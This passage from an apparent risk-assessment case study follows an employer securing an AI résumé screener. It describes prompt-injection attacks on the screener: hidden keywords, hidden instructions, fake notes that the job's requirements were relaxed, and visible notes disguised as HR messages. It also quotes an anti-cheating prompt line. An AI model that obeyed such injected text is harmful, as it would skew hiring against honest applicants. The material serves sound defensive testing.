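Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some cases. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had both passed, but finding none in 100 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%. The true share in the set used for this check could therefore be anywhere from 1.2% to about 4%. However, they also estimate that about 14% of the detector's flags are wrong. In one set, the share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025.

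The team takes its success rates from *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on 150 job-candidate pairs. Each model rated a candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if the rating rose. Hidden keywords succeeded 7% to 23% of the time on ten of the twelve model settings, and more than 80% of the time on the other two. On the same ten settings, a simple instruction succeeded 8% to 39% of the time, and hidden notes claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements succeeded 33% to 98% of the time.

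The employer enters 10% for keywords and 60% for instructions, since an applicant may well choose the more effective kind. The 10% is the weaker guess, because Mu and colleagues tested language models and the employer's scoring model is a different kind of system. The attacks affected more than borderline cases. The models upgraded 42% of the 19 pairs that three human reviewers had unanimously judged unsuitable, compared with 5% without an attack.

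The number of attempts and the success rate also affect each other. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models ranked pools of ten equally qualified candidates. When one candidate added a line of self-promotion or an instruction, that candidate's rank improved in 7% to 86% of rounds, depending on the model and the wording. The advantage shrank as more candidates did the same, and with the more susceptible model it was close to zero once about 80% of candidates did.

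If 1% of applicants manipulate their résumés, the chance that a manipulator faces no other manipulator among nine competing applicants is 0.99⁹, or 91%. If 10% do, the chance is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The employer can therefore use success rates for a lone attacker today, but those rates would be too high if the practice became common.

The recruitment department guessed the losses. An undeserved interview costs €200 in staff time, and one in 50 leads to a bad hire that costs €20,000, so the average loss is €200 + 0.02 × €20,000 = €600. A successful poisoning attack leads to 100 undeserved interviews (€60,000) and €40,000 of investigation and retraining. A complaint about membership inference costs €5,000. Each risk in the register below is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the loss. All the figures in the register are illustrative.

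| Scenario | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes a year | Loss per success | Loss a year | Lost interviews a year | Serious harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by wording | 180 | 10% | 18 | €600 | **€10,800** | **18** | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 20 | 60% | 12 | €600 | €7,200 | **12** | 0 |
| Poisoning | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | €100,000 | €5,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Membership inference | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | €5,000 | €500 | 0 | **0.1** |

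Bold figures are over the limit. If the employer had used only the euro column, it would have treated evasion and accepted every other risk. Membership inference has by far the smallest euro loss, but somebody could lose their job because of it once in ten years, which is twice the limit.

### Varying the uncertain inputs

The team next picks the least certain input in each row and varies it tenfold in both directions.

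| Scenario | Uncertain input | Loss a year at one tenth | Loss a year as entered | Loss a year at ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by wording | Success rate: 1%, 10%, 100% | €1,080 | €10,800 | €108,000 |
| Prompt injection | Attempts: 2, 20, 200 | €720 | €7,200 | €72,000 |
| Poisoning | Attempts: 0.01, 0.1, 1 | €500 | €5,000 | €50,000 |
| Membership inference | Attempts: 0.2, 2, 20 | €50 | €500 | €5,000 |

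Poisoning moves from third place to first if an agency tries it once a year instead of once in ten years, and ties for last if the agency tries it once a century. Prompt injection also comes first if attempts are ten times more frequent and the other inputs stay the same. Even the 100% success rate for evasion is conceivable, because keywords nearly always worked on two settings. The order of the top three is therefore too uncertain for the employer to base its spending on.

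The employer can remove some of the uncertainty at little expense. The detector that Zhang and colleagues used costs about $0.0001 per résumé, so the employer could search last year's 20,000 applications for about $2. Someone would then need a few days to check about 200 flags. The employer can measure both success rates by testing.

Neither a search nor a test will reveal the number of poisoning attempts, so the team works backwards from the limits. The loss reaches the €10,000 limit when *F* × 0.5 × €100,000 = €10,000, so *F* = 0.2, or one attempt every five years. The limit of ten lost interviews gives the same answer. The employer works with several agencies that earn money from each hire. The risk owner isn't confident that all of them together would try less than once every five years, so poisoning gets a control too.

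### Choosing the controls

The simplest defence against prompt injection is an extra line in the language model's instructions. Mu and colleagues tested a line instructing models to classify anyone trying to cheat as no match. In their detailed comparison of defences, it reduced the attack success rate by about ten percentage points on average, but only from 80.9% to 80.7% for notes about relaxed requirements. The share of honest candidates rated as a match also fell, from 46.2% to 33.7%.

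A similar drop at this employer would downgrade 2,500 honest applicants a year to prevent some of the 12 lost interviews. A few of the downgrades might be deserved, since the human reviewers agreed on only 20 of 61 pairs. But the defence would probably harm far more applicants than the attack, and an assessment that counted only attacks would not show this harm. Mu and colleagues got better results by training a model to recognise foreign instructions, but this employer rents its model and can't retrain it.

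Off-the-shelf detectors aren't much help either. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose ones on 10,000 résumés. Two found no more than 7% of the manipulated résumés. The third found 87%, but fewer than one in 100 of the résumés it flagged had been manipulated. If it flagged the employer's 20,000 applications at the same rate, it would flag about 19,000 of them.

Removing the hidden text is more promising. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) recommends passing on only the text a reader would see, and putting it in a separate field marked as data. On 72 manipulated résumés, extracting only visible text reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 33%. Two further filters reduced it to 17%, and the marked field alone reduced it to zero.

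The result was zero because Barach simulated the screener and programmed it to ignore instructions inside the field. Barach acknowledges that a real model would follow some of them. The more useful observation is that applicants risk detection whether they hide instructions or leave them visible. Hidden text is suspicious whatever it contains, so software can find it without understanding it. Visible instructions may get past the software, but a recruiter can read them.

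The employer chooses five controls:

- The software turns each page into an image and extracts text only from the image. (The first version of *ResumeShield* doesn't handle PDF files.) This treats both hidden keywords and hidden instructions.
- The language model receives the application in a marked field, has no tools and can't change the score. For each requirement it marks as met, it has to point to the relevant passage, and the recruiter sees the original alongside.
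- A person reviews every application flagged for hidden text. About 30 of the roughly 200 flags a year will be wrong, so a flag never leads to automatic rejection.
- Before each quarterly release, the employer compares the old and new scoring models on 500 past applications. It also retrains the model without each large agency's records, to see whether that agency's weaker candidates suddenly score much lower.
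- The careers website stops showing applicants their scores.

The comparison of models is based on NIST's entry on impact analyses (CM-04), which warns that minor changes in configuration can significantly alter a model's behaviour. Hiding the score fits SC-07(10), which covers preventing the release of information that helps attackers plan privacy attacks. An attacker who tries membership inference now sees only an invitation or a rejection. If that lowers the success rate from 5% to 1%, the expected serious harm falls to 0.02 a year, within the limit.

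These entries come from the overlay for predictive AI, so they cover only the scoring model. The language model belongs under the planned volume on generative AI. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays, but until it publishes that volume, the employer has to find controls for the summaries elsewhere.

Two entries in the Statement of Applicability look like this.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
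|---|---|---|
| Control | Change management, applied to every new version of the scoring model | Text extraction from page images only |
| Source | Annex A, applied with the help of CM-04 | Own design, following *ResumeShield* |
| Reason | An agency could poison the model through interview outcomes | Applicants hide keywords and instructions in their files |
| Implemented | Yes, since the last quarterly release | Yes, for PDF and word-processor files |
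| Evidence | Comparison report for each release, including the results without each large agency's records | Test report; monthly count of files with hidden text |

The employer also records why it rejected the anti-cheating instruction, because somebody will probably suggest it again. The standard doesn't require this record for a control that isn't in Annex A.

### The test plan

The team tests prompt injection with the new controls in place. It derives the pass criterion from the high estimate of 200 attempts a year. At most ten of these may cause an applicant to lose an interview, so the success rate has to be below 10/200, or 5%. The loss would then be at most 200 × 0.05 × €600 = €6,000, which is also within the limit.

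| Part of the plan | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An applicant who controls the whole file and knows that the employer uses AI, but sees only an invitation or a rejection |
| Extra help for the testers | They know the defences and may rehearse without limit on the supplier's model |
| Material | 200 invented applications, each missing one or two requirements and each with different added text |
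| Kinds of attack | 50 hidden instructions, 50 visible instructions, 50 notes about relaxed requirements, 50 written after studying the earlier failures |
| Success | The summary marks a requirement as met that it marked as not met without the added text |
| Check | Run each apparent success ten more times with the added text and ten times without it |
| Pass criterion | No more than 4 successes in 200 |
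| Honest applicants | In 600 past applications without hidden text, no requirement changes from met to not met because of the new text extraction |

The attacker in the first row matches the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, who assume that applicants can't query the system. That assumption is realistic for the employer's own system, but anyone can rent the language model it uses and practise on that, so the testers may do the same.

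The applications in the test are near misses because Baxi and colleagues found that manipulation matters most when candidates are close in quality. The definition of success includes some changes that wouldn't have led to an interview, so it slightly overstates the risk.

The employer could have used 59 attempts and allowed no successes, which would also show a rate below 5%. But a good system with a true rate of 1% would pass this shorter test only 55% of the time. The same system would pass the longer test about 95% of the time, while a system with a true rate of 5% would pass it less than 3% of the time.

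The check on honest applicants needs more applications than the attack test. The employer interviews one applicant in ten, so an error rate of 0.5%, or about 100 misread applications out of 20,000 a year, would deprive about ten people of an interview. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the check needs about 600 applications with no errors.

The plan also lists what would make the result out of date:

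- a new version of the language model, or a change to its settings
- a change to its instructions or to the text extraction
- a new file format
- a newly published attack on similar systems
- more than 15 applications with visible instructions in one quarter.

Settings belong on the list because Mu and colleagues found that attacks on the same model, GPT-5 Mini, succeeded about 95% of the time when it did minimal reasoning and about 20% of the time when it did a lot. A supplier that reduced the amount of reasoning to save money could invalidate the test result without changing the model's name. The employer therefore asks in the supplier agreement for notice of such changes.

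### The result and the decision

Three of the 200 attacks succeed, so the system meets the pass criterion. The observed rate is 1.5%. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which three or fewer successes would be only 5% likely:

Σ C(200, *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3

Here C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attacks out of 200. The solution is *p* = 3.83%. (With no successes, the bound would have been about 3/200, or 1.5%.) At 200 attempts a year, a rate of 3.83% means up to 7.7 lost interviews and about €4,600 in losses, both within the limits.

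However, all three successes came from the last 50 attacks, which the testers wrote after studying the attacks that had failed. They were visible notes worded like messages from the human resources department. For these 50 attacks, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is 14.8%. The overall bound applies only if real applicants use the four kinds of attack in the same proportions as the testers did, and nobody knows whether they will.

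At 14.8%, 67 attempts a year would reach the limit of ten lost interviews. Zhang and colleagues counted only hidden text, so they give no figure for visible notes. The risk owner must judge whether more than 67 applicants a year would write a fake message where a recruiter can read it. That seems unlikely, and recruiters can check by counting the messages they find.

The check on honest applicants fails the first time. The software misses a requirement in two of the 600 applications because it reads straight across a page with two columns. The team corrects this, repeats the check on 600 different applications, and finds no errors.

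The decision then goes on file.

| Field | Residual-risk decision (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Risk accepted | Prompt injection by applicants, with the tested versions of the language model, its settings and the text extraction |
| Size | Up to 3.83% success for the tested mix of attacks; up to 14.8% for visible notes written with knowledge of the defences |
| Not tested | Applications in languages other than English; an attacker who has seen the employer's instructions to the language model |
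| Conditions | Recruiters report every visible instruction; English-language applications only until the team has tested others |
| Loss to the employer accepted by | Head of recruitment, as risk owner |
| Harm to applicants judged within the limit by | Head of compliance |
| Valid until | The next retest trigger, or twelve months |

The second signature records that someone who gains nothing from faster hiring has compared the result with the limit for harm, not that applicants have agreed to anything. The condition about languages has a drawback, because recruiters have to read the other applications without a summary and may give those applicants less attention or more.

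### Which steps needed an addition

The employer could do all of this within an ISMS certified under ISO/IEC 27001.

| Step | ISO procedure | What the employer added |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Unchanged | – |
| Risk criteria | Extended | A scale for harm to applicants, with its own limits |
| Assets | Unchanged | – |
| Threats and vulnerabilities | Extended | What the attacker knows, controls and gets to see |
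| Likelihood | Extended | Separate attempts and success rates, each varied when uncertain |
| Comparison with the criteria | Unchanged | – |
| Choice of controls | Extended | Controls of its own design, and a check on whether each one harms honest applicants |
| Statement of Applicability | Unchanged | – |
| Testing | Extended | A definition of success, a number of trials and an upper bound |
| Acceptance of residual risk | Extended | A second signature for harm to applicants, and a list of what nobody tested |
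| Reassessment after significant change | Unchanged | – (the retest triggers define "significant") |
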